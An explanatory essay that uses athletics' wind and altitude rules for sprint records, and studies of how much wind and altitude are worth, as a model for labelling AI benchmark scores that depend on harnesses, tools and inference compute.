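# Wind and altitude rules in sprinting as a template for labelling assisted AI benchmark results

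## What a sprint record and a benchmark score each claim to measure

Sprint times depend partly on the wind, and scores on artificial intelligence (AI) tests depend partly on the software and computing power supporting the system being tested. On 1 July 2026 the Italian sprinter Marcell Jacobs won a 100-metre race in Eisenstadt, Austria, in 9.67 seconds. Only Usain Bolt has ever run faster, according to Watch Athletics' *Jacobs storms to wind-assisted 9.67, third-fastest 100m ever in all conditions*. The time cannot be a record, however, because the tailwind averaged 4.1 metres per second (m/s) and the limit is 2.0 m/s. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's AI model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 test with one set of supporting software and 99.9% with another.

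Athletics has a written rule for Jacobs's case, but AI evaluators have nothing so settled for Astra's. In January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, published a notice titled *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which describes consistent practices for AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

### Winning a race and setting a record

A race shows which of its runners was fastest that day. Jacobs won his final ahead of Romell Glave of Britain, who ran 9.76. The six finalists ran together on the same straight with much the same wind behind them, so the finishing order is fair however hard the wind blew.

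A record lets people compare performances from different places and years, by athletes who may never have met. In *The idea of the record*, Parry (2006) distinguishes this aim from winning a particular contest, which he calls "relative emulation". "Universal emulation" is matching or beating the best measured performance of its kind, across time and place, on a list kept by an accepted authority. Ancient Greek runners had only relative emulation. Following the historian Richard Mandell, Parry traces universal emulation to 18th-century England, where people began to race against time or distance once they had instruments precise enough to measure them.

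The results from Eisenstadt show why comparing across races is harder. Rohan Browning of Australia won the men's B final in 9.89, a tenth of a second faster than Yoshihide Kiryu of Japan, who came fourth in the A final. But the wind reading (the average wind speed along the running direction, with a plus for a tailwind) was +4.7 m/s in Browning's race and +4.1 m/s in Kiryu's. We can't tell from the times alone whether Browning ran better, even though both races were at the same meeting on the same evening. There is more to account for when comparing Eisenstadt in 2026 with Berlin in 2009, where Bolt set the world record of 9.58.

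Football doesn't need any of this. Parry points out that the sport has scarcely any meaningful world records, because matches take place in such different conditions, and that footballers care little about such records. The pitch has to be the same for both teams on the day, but it can differ from other pitches.

Both kinds of comparison occur in AI testing. A company choosing between two models can run both at the same time in identical software, which is like a race. A public leaderboard is closer to a record book, because its results accumulate over months as new models come out. Like a record book, it needs results obtained under similar conditions, or at least a note of what the conditions were.

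World Athletics' *Competition Rules* (amendments effective from November 2023) also require the governing body to ratify a performance, meaning formally check and accept it, before it becomes a world record. Parry retells a case from before such checks existed. Peter Radford, a former Olympic sprinter, argued in 2004 that professional runners had probably run a mile in under four minutes for wagers in the 18th century, long before Roger Bannister did it in 1954. Those runs have no standing as records, partly because nobody can now confirm the distance, the timing or whether the ground was level, and partly, in Radford's view, because the Victorians who codified the sport wanted to keep out people who ran for money. People choose the conditions for a record, and those conditions can exclude real performances.

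### From a prompt to a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking them, so that different AI systems can take the same test. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a simple example in which the AI has to fix software that lets people log in with an empty password field.

The prompt is the text that sets the job. It goes to the model, the trained network that takes in text and produces text. A model can do little with this prompt by itself. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that a model answers once and stops, and has no memory between calls. It can write a request to open a file but cannot open one, so without help it could only guess what the login code looks like.

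The harness is the software around the model that gives it the task, keeps its memory, runs its tools and controls when it stops. In the login task, the harness sends the model the prompt and a list of tools, such as tools for reading files, editing them and running tests. The model replies with a request, in a set format, to read the login file. The harness opens the file, adds the contents to the running text and calls the model again, an exchange known as tool use. Next the model writes a repair and the harness saves it. The model requests the tests, one of them fails, the harness passes back the error message, and the model writes a second repair. The loop ends when the model reports that it has finished or when it reaches a limit on steps or spending.

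Then a grader checks the result. Here the grader is a small program that tries to log in twice, once with an empty password and once with no password value. If the software refuses both attempts, the task is a pass. In the simplest benchmarks, the score is the percentage of tasks passed.

ARC-AGI-3 has a more elaborate marking rule. Its tasks are small games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The paper that describes the test, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), sets out a rule for scoring each level, which divides the number of actions in a human baseline by the number the AI took and squares the result. If the human baseline is 10 actions and the AI takes 100, the level score is (10/100)², or 1%, even though the AI completed the level. Astra's score of 62.7% therefore does not mean that it solved 62.7% of the games.

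The word "scaffold" causes a good deal of confusion in this field. Some writers keep it for the instructions, tool descriptions and memory rules that the model works from, and use "harness" for the loop that calls the model and runs the tools. Hugging Face draws that line, but also records the broader usage, in which everything that is not the model is the harness. Anthropic treats the two words as synonyms. For comparing scores the broad sense is the useful one, and in that sense a scaffold is a harness. (An "evaluation harness" is a different thing again: the machinery that hands out the tasks and collects the grades.)

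Inference compute is the computing power used to answer, as opposed to training. An evaluator can raise it by letting the model reason for longer before it replies, and many models have a setting for this, usually called "reasoning effort". The evaluator can also allow a bigger budget for the whole task, or more attempts. Suppose a model in a given harness repairs the login fault in 75% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. If the benchmark allows three attempts and counts a pass when any one of them works, the chance of a pass is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. If all three have to work, it is 0.75³, or about 42%. The same model in the same harness could therefore be reported at 42%, 75% or 98%, depending on how many attempts are allowed and how many must work.

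### Assistance and the reference condition

Wind, thin air, harnesses, tools and extra inference compute all lie outside the athlete or the model, and all change the result. The general word for them is assistance, which does not imply cheating. Jacobs did nothing wrong in Eisenstadt, and a model needs some software around it to do anything useful.

Inference compute fits the definition less well than the others, because the model itself does the extra reasoning. But the tester sets the compute budget, and the trained network is the same at every setting, so a score that rises with the budget reflects a change in the test conditions.

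Calling a result assisted requires a reference condition, the agreed situation in which a result counts as unassisted. For sprints it is still air at sea level, which a runner might actually encounter. AI testing has no equally natural reference condition. A model can answer a single question with almost no supporting software, but it cannot play a game of several hundred moves unless software shows it the board, sends its moves and carries information forward from one turn to the next. Someone has to decide how much that software should do in the reference condition.

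ARC Prize, the organisation that runs ARC-AGI-3, has made such a decision. Its Standard harness is a minimal interface that is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. Astra's 62.7% comes from this harness. The 99.9% comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses the model maker's own memory features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run its own code. It cautions that those results show the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter or scratch pad. The choice of reference condition therefore depends partly on the comparison one wants to make, since a condition that is fair between two models may be unfair between a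 model and a person.

Evaluators also want different things from a score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators from nine countries and the European Union, addresses this in its guidance for outside testers, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance holds that marking should always be the same for every model, but that prompts and settings should stay fixed only sometimes. An evaluator who wants to know what a model is capable of has to draw out its best performance, and a prompt that suits the model badly reveals little about that. Someone assessing whether a model could help with a cyberattack has good reason to give it the equivalent of a tailwind, such as a strong harness and a large budget, since an attacker could use both.

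Anthropic notes that a test of an "agent", an AI system that carries out tasks by using tools in a loop, is a test of the harness and the model working together. Someone who buys a coding product gets both, so the combined score is the one that matters to them, and they may object to the word "assistance". The objection is sound when the score describes the product, but not when the same score appears in a table of models that leaves out the harness.

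That has already happened with Astra. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's launch coverage put Astra's 99.9% next to 7.8% for another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The lower figure came from the Standard harness. Both numbers were accurate, but the gap between them reflected differences in both the models and the harnesses.

### Exclude, label or correct

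A record-keeper can handle an assisted result in three ways. The first is to exclude it from the records, as athletics does with wind. World Athletics will not ratify a time as a record if the average tailwind was above 2 m/s, but the race result still stands, so Jacobs keeps his win.

The second is to label it, which means publishing the result with the condition that helped it. Juck (2026), in a race report from Eisenstadt, printed Jacobs's time as "9.67w (4.1)", where w means wind-assisted and 4.1 is the wind reading. Athletics also labels marks set at 1,000 m or more above sea level, but unlike wind-assisted marks, these can still be records. In AI, ARC Prize plans to show results from both of its harnesses on its leaderboard, each labelled with its test condition.

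The third is to correct the result by estimating what it would have been in the reference condition. For a sprint, this gives a still-air equivalent, which is the time the same run would have taken at sea level with no wind.

Labelling a result requires only that somebody measured or wrote down the condition. Excluding it also requires an agreed limit. Correcting it is the most demanding, because it requires a formula for how much the assistance helped. A bad formula can do more harm than none, since a corrected figure looks as exact as a measured one. The question is which of these treatments, if any, suits AI scores, where people design the assistance themselves and no single body keeps the official records.

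## How athletics decides which sprint marks count

Athletics uses all three treatments. It excludes wind-assisted times from the records, labels altitude marks, and corrects for wind when it ranks athletes on a season's results.

World Athletics publishes the record rules in two documents. The Competition Rules cover records, and the Technical Rules cover how officials run each event and measure the wind. World Athletics issued a new edition of both in January 2026 and amended it in March and July. The wind measurement and record ratification figures below come from the edition amended to November 2023, so the current text may differ in some details.

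### Measuring the wind

Masai Russell of the United States ran the 100 metres hurdles in 12.09 seconds in Zurich on 27 August 2026. World Athletics' press release *Ratified* confirmed the time as the world record on 9 November. It replaced the 12.12 that Tobi Amusan of Nigeria ran in Oregon in 2022. For the time to be ratified, the wind reading had to be +2.0 m/s or lower, and officials had to measure it by a set procedure.

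The wind gauge stands beside the straight, next to lane 1 and at most 2 metres from the track. For the 100 metres, the 200 metres and the sprint hurdles, it is 50 metres from the finish line, which was the halfway point of Russell's race. It measures the wind 1.22 metres above the ground, give or take 5 centimetres.

Any performance submitted as a world record needs a wind reading from a non-mechanical gauge, which has no propeller or other moving parts. A common type sends pulses of ultrasound through the air and calculates the wind speed from their travel time. Smaller meetings may still use mechanical gauges, which should have some protection against crosswinds. An organisation accredited by the national measurement authority must have checked the accuracy of either type.

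Only the part of the wind that blows along the running direction counts. If a wind of 3 m/s blows at 60 degrees to the track, that part is 3 × cos 60°, or 1.5 m/s, so the reading should be +1.5.

Wind measurement starts at the flash or smoke of the starter's gun. It lasts 10 seconds in the 100 metres and 13 seconds in the 100 and 110 metres hurdles. The 200 metres begins on a bend, so the gauge normally starts when the first runner enters the straight and runs for 10 seconds. These intervals are fixed regardless of how fast the race is. Russell finished 0.91 seconds before her 13 seconds ended, and the wind after she crossed the line still counted towards her reading.

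The wind reading is the average over the whole interval. If a 100-metre race has a tailwind of 3.0 m/s for the first five seconds and 1.0 m/s for the next five, the reading is +2.0, the same as for a steady tailwind of 2.0 m/s.

The last step is to round the average wind reading up to the next tenth, so +2.03 becomes +2.1 and −2.03 becomes −2.0. This counts any fraction of a tenth against the athlete, whereas ordinary rounding would turn +2.03 into +2.0, and the time could then count as a record.

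### Applying for a record

Even when the wind reading is acceptable, the athletics federation of the country where the race took place has to apply for a fast time to be recognised as a record. For Russell's time, that was the Swiss federation. It had 30 days, until 26 September, to send in the official form, with a copy to the federation in the United States.

The application to ratify a record includes the meeting's programme, the complete results, the photo-finish image and the image from the "zero control test", which checks that the timing system starts when the gun fires. The federation must also submit wind data for any outdoor race of 200 metres or less on a standard track. The results must show the runners' reaction times, as recorded by the starting blocks. The athlete must take a drug test straight after the event, and World Athletics will not ratify a record without one.

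Other conditions concern the meeting. The national federation must have arranged, advertised and authorised it before the day, at least three athletes must have genuinely competed in the event, and the track must meet World Athletics' specifications. A sprinter who ran alone could not claim a record, even in still air measured with an accurate gauge.

The president and the chief executive of World Athletics can together ratify a record. If they have doubts, they refer it to the organisation's Council. If the answer is no, the chief executive has to give the reasons. Russell's time became an official record 74 days after the race.

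### At +2.0, at +2.1 and with no reading

A time with a wind reading of +2.0 metres per second is eligible to be a record on the same terms as a time run in still air, without adjustment. A time with a reading of +2.1 cannot be a record. Because readings are rounded, the actual wind speeds in the two cases can differ by as little as a hundredth of a metre per second.

At the 2022 world championships in Oregon, Amusan ran one race within the wind limit and one over it on the same day. She ran 12.12 in her semi-final with a wind reading of +0.9, then won the final in 12.06 with +2.5. The slower semi-final time became the record, since World Athletics accepts records from qualifying rounds. Russell was therefore able to break the record four years later with a time slower than Amusan's 12.06.

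The wind limit also affects seeding. For major championships, World Athletics advises organisers to seed the first-round heats by each athlete's best time set in valid conditions with a wind reading. But a meeting can keep its own records regardless of wind if its regulations allow it. Jacobs's 9.67 could be a meeting record in Eisenstadt under such a rule.

Within a single competition, officials don't adjust times for wind. Runners from different heats may compete on time for the last places in the next round, even if one heat had a tailwind and another a headwind. Organisers draw lots for the order of the heats, and World Athletics gives a possible change in the wind as one reason. The draw leaves to chance who gets the better conditions, but it doesn't make the times comparable.

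On its page about which performances it recognises, World Athletics classes times with no wind reading as "illegal", along with times run with too much wind. "Illegal" here means ineligible and doesn't imply wrongdoing. Anyone claiming a time has to show that the wind was within the limit.

Rejecting times without a wind reading is hard on athletes, who don't control the gauge and can lose a record because an official forgot to switch it on. But if those times counted as still-air times, organisers who wanted a record would have a reason to leave the gauge off on windy days.

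A mark may be rejected even with an acceptable wind reading. The Cuban long jumper Iván Pedroso jumped 8.96 metres at Sestriere in Italy, further than the world record at the time, with a reading of +1.2, within the 2.0 limit that the long jump shares with the sprints. According to Rethinking Athletics' *wind effects* (2014), the jump did not become a record because a judge had been standing in the way of the gauge. The post deplores the decision, but it is consistent with the rule on missing readings, because an obstructed gauge gives little more evidence about the wind on the runway than no gauge at all.

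### Where the 2.0 limit came from

World Athletics states the limit in its rules without giving a reason for the number. The fullest explanation comes from the same blog, Rethinking Athletics. Its article *imperative changes wind measurements* (2020) reports that an experimental study in the early 1930s found that a tailwind had to stay below 1 m/s to give a runner an advantage of no more than 0.1 seconds. Timekeepers then used hand-held watches, and a new record had to beat the old one by at least 0.1 seconds. A limit of 1 m/s would therefore keep the wind's help to no more than the smallest margin needed for a new record.

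Germany proposed a tailwind limit of 1 m/s, but the sport's governing body, then called the IAAF, settled on 2 m/s at its 1936 congress in Berlin. The blog Rethinking Athletics describes this as a compromise to avoid invalidating too many performances. By the blog's count, roughly half of the best 100-metre performances of all time had a tailwind above 1 m/s, so the stricter limit would exclude them.

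This explanation comes from one blog, written about eighty years after the congress. A wish to save performances explains why the delegates set the limit above 1 m/s, but not why they chose 2 rather than 1.5 or 2.5. The most likely reason is that 2 was a round number most of them could accept.

The original reasoning also no longer holds. Sprint records now require automatic timing to a hundredth of a second, and Russell beat the old record by 0.03 seconds. If 1 m/s of wind were worth 0.1 seconds, as in the 1930s study, the limit would now have to be about 0.1 m/s to keep the wind's help down to the smallest possible improvement, and almost any tailwind would rule out a record.

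Rethinking Athletics calls the limit "quite arbitrary", and the exact number is, but the sport needed some number. Everybody knows this one before the race, and it has hardly changed in ninety years, so Russell's record and a record from the 1950s were set under the same wind limit. Switching to a better-founded figure now would either strike out old records or leave the list with two standards.

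### Altitude

Athletics has no comparable limit for altitude. The record conditions in the Competition Rules cover the length of the track, the radius of its bends, the timing and the starting blocks, but not the stadium's altitude. Results and record lists label times from venues at 1,000 metres or more, usually with the letter A. These times can still be world records, although thin air helps sprinters somewhat by reducing air resistance.

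The label is also cruder than a wind reading. A reading gives the wind speed to a tenth of a metre per second, so a reader can tell +0.3 from +1.9. The letter A is the same for a stadium at 1,000 metres as for one in Mexico City, at about 2,240 metres, and a stadium at 950 metres gets no letter. But the label is nearly impossible to get wrong, because a stadium's altitude doesn't change and nobody has to measure it during the race.

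At the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, Bob Beamon broke the long jump world record by nearly two feet, and athletes set several other world records. The Christian Science Monitor's *10 little-known stories about the Olympics* notes that thin air usually gets the credit, but that Beamon and others probably also had the maximum legal tailwind. The wind reading for several of the records was exactly the limit of 2.0 m/s, which the newspaper calls odd and perhaps suspicious. It also quotes the author David Wallechinsky on the Mexican organisers' "unusual method" of measuring the wind. If the readings were right, these athletes had the most wind the rules allow as well as the help of altitude, and their marks were as valid as any set in still air at sea level.

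World Athletics does not explain in its rules why it treats wind and altitude so differently. One plausible reason is that a wind limit rules out a stadium only on some afternoons, whereas an altitude limit would permanently rule out every stadium in Nairobi, Addis Ababa and Johannesburg. Another possible reason is that altitude doesn't help in long races, where the shortage of oxygen slows runners more than the thinner air speeds them up.

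These are reasons for accepting records set in high-altitude cities, but they don't make a time from Mexico City comparable with one from Zurich. Readers who see the label still have to adjust for altitude themselves.

The organisation is stricter about running downhill than about altitude. A road-running record can be set at any altitude, but the finish may be lower than the start by no more than 1 metre per kilometre, which is 5 metres in a 5-kilometre race.

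### Correcting for wind in the world rankings

World Athletics also ranks athletes, and for this purpose it counts wind-assisted marks but does more than label them. Under *Track & Field Events*, the ranking rules in force since 1 January 2026, each performance earns a result score from tables that convert times and distances into points. The athlete's finishing place may earn further points. A sprinter's ranking score is the average of at least five of these totals, normally from the previous 12 months.

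The wind correction changes the result score but not the recorded time. Each metre per second of wind is worth 6 points. Any headwind adds points. No points are deducted for a tailwind of up to 2.0 m/s, but above that the deduction applies to the full wind speed, not just the excess.

| Wind reading (m/s) | Eligible for a world record? | Change to the result score |
|---|---|---|
| −2.0 | Yes | +12 points |
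| −1.0 | Yes | +6 points |
| 0 to +2.0 | Yes | None |
| +2.1 | No | −12.6 points |
| +3.0 | No | −18 points |
| +4.1 (Jacobs in Eisenstadt) | No | −24.6 points |
| No reading | No | −30 points |

Tailwinds are corrected only above 2.0 m/s, so the same effort can score more with a tailwind of 2.0 m/s than with one of 2.1 m/s. Suppose a run would be worth 1,200 points in still air and the correction of 6 points per metre per second is exactly right. A headwind of 2.0 m/s would reduce the score to 1,188, and a tailwind of 2.1 m/s would raise it to 1,212.6. The correction brings both back to 1,200. With a tailwind of 2.0 m/s, the athlete keeps a score of 1,212 because no correction applies.

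The best wind for an athlete's ranking is therefore +2.0, which is worth 12 unearned points. That is nearly the difference between first and second place at a national championship, where the winner gets 70 points for placing and the runner-up 56. Averaged over five performances, the 12 points come to 2.4. World Athletics could remove the jump by deducting points for tailwinds starting at +0.1, as it adds them for headwinds. But then a world record set with a legal tailwind would lose ranking points, which is probably why tailwinds up to +2.0 carry no deduction.

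The correction is also rough because it applies the same rate of 6 points to the 100 metres, the 200 metres, both sprint hurdles, the long jump and the triple jump, even though a 200-metre runner spends only half the race on the straight where the gauge stands. A single rate is easy to apply and check, but it can't be equally accurate for all six events. The points feed into an average, so they can tolerate an error that would be unacceptable in a world record, where a hundredth of a second can matter.

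The rankings deduct 30 points from a mark with no wind reading, the same as for a tailwind of 5.0 m/s. The mark still earns some credit, but the burden of proof stays on the claimant. The deduction gives athletes a reason to have the wind measured, except in stronger tailwinds. A tailwind of 6.0 m/s brings a 36-point deduction, so an athlete would be better off with no reading.

A long jumper whose final result was wind-assisted can instead count their best jump with a wind of 2.0 m/s or less, if it gives the higher score. Sprinters don't have this option because they get only one run per race.

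The correction does not include altitude, so a 100-metre time from Mexico City loses no points for it. For track and field events, only the wind reading and this option for jumpers can change a result score. World Athletics' *Overall Rankings*, which compare athletes across all events, also adjust for downhill road courses. A result from a course that drops by more than 1 metre per kilometre loses points at the same kind of rate, so one from a course that drops by 1.1 metres per kilometre loses 6.6 points.

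### The looser rule for combined events

The men's decathlon combines points from ten events, and the women's heptathlon from seven. Officials measure the wind in three events of each: the 100 metres, long jump and 110 metres hurdles in the decathlon, and the 100 metres hurdles, 200 metres and long jump in the heptathlon. If every one of those events had to meet the limit of 2.0 metres per second, a single gust could stop a two-day total from counting as a record.

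For a world record in a combined event, the average of the three wind readings must be no higher than +2.0, with headwinds counted as negative numbers. A decathlete with readings of +4.5, +0.4 and +0.3 averages about +1.7, so the total can be a record. The 100-metre time, run with the +4.5 wind, counts in full towards that total, although it could never be a 100-metre record itself.

The rule for ordinary recognition is looser still. The World Athletics page on valid performances, which is undated and still uses the name IAAF, requires only that either no single reading is above +4.0 or the average is no higher than +2.0. Readings of +3.0 in all three events would pass, because none is above +4.0, but the average of +3.0 would rule out a world record. The 2026 rankings similarly deduct 24 points only when a reading is above +4.0 and the average is above +2.0, or when any reading is missing.

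This looser rule also used to apply to world records in combined events. A February 2010 reader comment on Decathlon 2000's *Rule change IAAF technical rules* quotes the IAAF rule of the time, which offered the same two alternatives. The edition amended to November 2023 includes only the average.

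## How many hundredths of a second wind and altitude are worth

Researchers broadly agree that a tailwind at the legal limit of 2.0 metres per second takes about 0.10 seconds off a world-class man's 100 metres. Estimates of the gain from Mexico City's altitude vary more widely, from 0.05 to 0.19 seconds. If the highest estimate is right, running at that altitude helps a sprinter more than the maximum legal tailwind does, even though athletics limits only wind.

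### Drag

Air resistance, or drag, grows with the density of the air and with the square of the runner's speed relative to it. For a sprinter running at 10 m/s, a 2 m/s tailwind lowers the relative speed from 10 m/s in still air to 8 m/s, and since (8/10)² is 0.64, drag falls by 36%. A 2 m/s headwind raises the relative speed to 12 m/s and increases drag by 44%, so a headwind adds more time than an equal tailwind saves.

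At 2,250 metres, the altitude most researchers use for Mexico City, air is about 25% less dense than at sea level, so drag at the same speed is about 25% lower.

The physicist J. R. Mureika, in *The Legality of Wind and Altitude Assisted Performances in the Sprints*, sums up the forces on a runner like this:

net force = propulsive force − internal resistance − drag

drag = ½ρA(v − w)²

All forces are per kilogram of body mass. The propulsive force is the runner's drive forward, which fades during the race. Internal resistance represents the limits of the runner's body, such as how fast the legs can turn over. In the drag term, ρ is the air density, v is the running speed and w is the wind speed along the running direction, positive for a tailwind. A is the runner's drag area divided by body mass. The drag area is the body's frontal area multiplied by a number that depends on how smoothly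 air flows around it.

In *A realistic quasi-physical model of the 100 metre dash*, Mureika uses a computer simulation that updates the runner's speed every thousandth of a second, based on the net force. He adjusted the model until its times at every 10 metres matched those of world-class sprinters. In still air at sea level, the modelled runner takes 9.700 seconds, excluding reaction time. A tailwind of 2.0 m/s reduces the time by 0.104 seconds, and a headwind of the same speed adds 0.130 seconds. With no wind, an altitude of 2,250 metres reduces the time by 0.075 seconds.

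Nobody knows a sprinter's drag area precisely, and Mureika chose his value partly because it reproduced the gain of about 0.1 seconds that earlier researchers had reported, so the wind figure is not independent evidence. The altitude figure is more of a prediction, because he didn't tune the model to match it.

### From a race time to a still-air equivalent

Running this model for every race would be inconvenient, so Mureika's *"Back-of-the-envelope" wind and altitude correction for 100 metre sprint times* derives a formula simple enough for a pocket calculator. It treats the sprinter as running at a constant speed, the average for the race, which is proportional to the propulsive force left after drag. If drag uses up 3% of the force and the wind removes a third of the drag, the runner goes about 1% faster.

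With 3% as the share, the formula is:

t₀ = t × [1.03 − 0.03 × e^(−0.000125H) × (1 − wt/100)²]

Here t is the official time in seconds, w the wind reading in metres per second, H the altitude of the stadium in metres, and t₀ the still-air equivalent. The exponential term gives air density as a fraction of its sea-level value. The runner's average speed is 100/t, so wt/100 is the wind speed as a fraction of the running speed, and the squared term is the factor by which the wind changes the drag. Mureika first put drag's share at 2.7% and later used 3%.

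For Marcell Jacobs in Eisenstadt, t is 9.67, w is 4.1 and H is about 182. The wind blew at 0.396 of his average speed. Squaring 1 − 0.396 gives about 0.364, so the wind removed nearly two-thirds of the drag. The air was 0.978 times as dense as at sea level. The bracket is therefore 1.03 − 0.03 × 0.978 × 0.364, or 1.0193, and multiplying it by 9.67 gives 9.86 seconds.

With a legal wind of 2.0 m/s, the equivalent time would have been 9.75 seconds, which the formula also converts to 9.86. The first 2.0 m/s of wind therefore saved Jacobs about 0.10 seconds and the next 2.1 m/s only about 0.08, because each additional m/s of wind reduces drag by less than the one before.

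The Italian news agency 9colonne reported that experts put the run at 9.87 or 9.88 "adjusted for a standard legal wind". This is probably a still-air time mislabelled as a legal-wind time, because a flat correction of 0.05 seconds for every metre per second of wind gives 9.875 in still air. The difference matters to Jacobs because his run in Eisenstadt would have beaten his personal best of 9.80 with a wind of +2.0, but not in still air. *What Marcell Jacobs's Wind-Aided 9.67 Says About His Career* (Merber, 2026) correctly uses still air as the reference point and values the run at "about a 9.84". Mureika's older figure of 2.7% gives the same time.

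Kenny Bednarek of the United States ran 9.72 in Los Angeles on 14 June 2026, but the wind reading was +2.4, above the +2.0 limit, so the time could not count as a record. If Los Angeles is treated as sea level, the formula converts this to 9.74 at +2.0, so the excess wind was worth about 0.02 seconds. NBC Sports' *Sha'Carri Richardson wins her 100m season debut at USATF LA Grand Prix* (2026) gives his best legal time as 9.79. The meeting record was 9.89, and World Athletics' *Davis-Woodhall leaps world-leading 7.20m in Los Angeles* (2026) says he would "almost certainly" have broken it in a slightly weaker wind. The converted time of 9.74 is 0.15 seconds faster than that record.

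The formula also helps to compare Rohan Browning and Yoshihide Kiryu, who ran in different finals in Eisenstadt.

| Run | Official time (s) | Wind reading (m/s) | Estimated time at +2.0 (s) | Still-air equivalent (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bednarek, Los Angeles | 9.72 | +2.4 | 9.74 | 9.84 |
| Jacobs, Eisenstadt | 9.67 | +4.1 | 9.75 | 9.86 |
| Browning, Eisenstadt | 9.89 | +4.7 | 9.99 | 10.10 |
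| Kiryu, Eisenstadt | 9.99 | +4.1 | 10.07 | 10.19 |

Browning's extra wind explains only about 0.02 of the 0.10 seconds between him and Kiryu, so he probably ran better. I would put less weight on Bednarek's 0.02-second lead over Jacobs, because changing drag's assumed share from 3% to 2.7% changes Jacobs's adjusted time by about the same amount.

Near the legal limit, a wind difference of 0.1 metres per second changes a time by about 0.004 seconds, which is less than the 0.01-second resolution of official times. Larger differences between legal winds can matter far more. Asafa Powell of Jamaica set a world record of 9.77 seconds in Athens in 2005 with a wind of +1.6 metres per second. Maurice Greene of the United States had run 9.79 on the same track six years earlier with a wind of +0.1. Mureika's formula gives still-air times of about 9.85 for Powell and 9.80 for Greene. By that estimate,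 Greene's run was better, although his official time was slower.

### Estimates of wind from race results

With enough race results from different winds, a researcher can see directly how times change with the wind reading, without having to guess a sprinter's drag area. Nicholas Linthorne, a sports scientist at Brunel University London, did this in 1994 and found that a tailwind of 2.0 m/s reduces times by about 0.10 seconds for elite men and 0.12 seconds for elite women.

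Linthorne (2016), in *Improvement in 100-m Sprint Performance at an Altitude of 2250 m*, calculates the still-air time as T + α(V − βV²), where T is the official time, V is the wind reading, and α and β are constants. He states that a +2.0 m/s wind is worth 0.10 seconds for men and 0.12 for women, but the printed constants give 0.09 for both. The paper almost certainly swaps α and β, which it prints as 0.050 and 0.0556 for men. Switching them produces exactly the stated values and makes the units consistent. The corrected equation gives Jacobs a time of 9.85 seconds before any allowance for altitude, within a hundredth of a second of the result from Mureika's formula.

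*Data-driven quantification of the effect of wind on athletics performance* (Moinat, Fabius and Emanuel, 2018) uses a much larger dataset, with 150,169 results from websites covering elite and lower-level meetings. Its statistical model accounts for differences in speed between athletes and changes in an athlete's form from season to season, so the estimated wind effect mainly reflects how the same person's results change with the wind.

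Canadian Running's *Effect of wind on track performance* reports their average gains at +2.0 as 0.125 seconds in the 100 metres, 0.140 in the 200 metres and 0.146 in the sprint hurdles. It also gives the formulas. For the 100 metres, with P as the official time and w as the wind reading, the corrected time is:

P − 0.0449w + 0.009459Pw − 0.0042w²

The average of 0.125 is higher than Linthorne's figure for men because most of the athletes were slower. At +2.0, the formula gives a gain of 0.08 seconds for a 10-second runner and 0.14 for a 13-second runner, or 69% more. Mureika's formula gives a similar difference of about 60%. Slower runners gain more because they spend longer in the wind and because the same wind reduces their speed relative to the air by a larger share.

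The Moinat formula converts Jacobs's 9.67 to 9.79, well below the 9.86 that Mureika's gives. I trust the Moinat formula less for a wind that strong. It predicts that the gain for a runner of his speed peaks at a tailwind of about 5.5 m/s and then shrinks, but a stronger tailwind would still reduce air resistance for a sprinter moving at over 10 m/s. The formula's squared term describes most of the results, and few races take place in such winds. At +2.0, where data are plentiful, estimates of the gain for elite men range only from about 0.08 to 0.10 seconds.

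### The dispute over Mexico City

The 1968 Olympics are the main natural experiment on altitude. Linthorne's 2016 paper compares them with 12 other Games between 1964 and 2012, using about 3,250 electronically timed performances from every round of the men's and women's 100 metres.

Linthorne first corrected every time for wind and kept each athlete's best performance at each Games. He then averaged the times of 20 men centred on the 30th-ranked man, and of 20 women centred on the 20th-ranked woman. He didn't use the top 20 because medallists' times are spread out, while times further down the list are closer together and give a steadier average. Sprinters have also become faster over the decades, so he fitted a curve to the average time of the world's 20 best sprinters in each year from 1950 to 2015, and used its shape to remove that trend from the Olympic averages.

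The men's average in Mexico City was 0.19 seconds faster than expected from the other Games, with a 90% confidence interval of ±0.02 seconds. For women, the gain was 0.21 ± 0.05 seconds. Linthorne tested the result by excluding the Games weakened by boycotts and the one held on cinders, and by adjusting for the moderate altitude of Munich and Atlanta. Each change moved the result by about 0.01 seconds or less.

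The narrow error range covers only the statistical scatter in the averages. Mexico City is the only high-altitude Games in the comparison, so the estimate can't separate the effect of altitude from anything else unusual about those Games, as Linthorne acknowledges. The other Games also differ from the trend for reasons he can't explain, and he lists air temperature, track stiffness and the time of year among the possible causes. Inaccurate wind readings could also have contributed. The Christian Science Monitor's doubts about how the organisers measured the wind in 1968 concerned particular records, but if the gauges generally read 1 m/s too low, that alone would account for about 0.05 of the 0.19 seconds.

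Hollings, Hopkins and Hume (2012) reached a lower figure without using data from Mexico City. According to Linthorne, they analysed 6,628 performances by 56 elite men between 2000 and 2009 and found that times at venues above 1,000 metres were 0.05 seconds faster than at lower venues, with a 99% confidence interval of ±0.02. Linthorne scales this up to about 0.10 ± 0.04 seconds at 2,250 metres. He objects that they did not allow for sprinters improving by about 0.04 seconds over the decade. However, their result does not depend on one competition, and their estimate for a wind of 2.0 m/s, 0.08 seconds, is close to other researchers' estimates.

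Linthorne (2017), in *Effect of Altitude on 100-m Sprint Times*, estimated the effect again using finalists' times from eight championships, including the Olympics, the Pan American Games and the US college championships. His estimate for men was 0.19 ± 0.10 seconds, the same central figure with a much wider range. He based it on only the three championships just named, which he considered the most reliable. Men's times showed no gain at the high venues of the African championships and the Central American and Caribbean championships, but Linthorne set those results aside because they rested on few competitions. That is a fair reason, but the choice matters a lot, because the plain average of the men's results from all six championships with high-altitude venues is 0.10 seconds.

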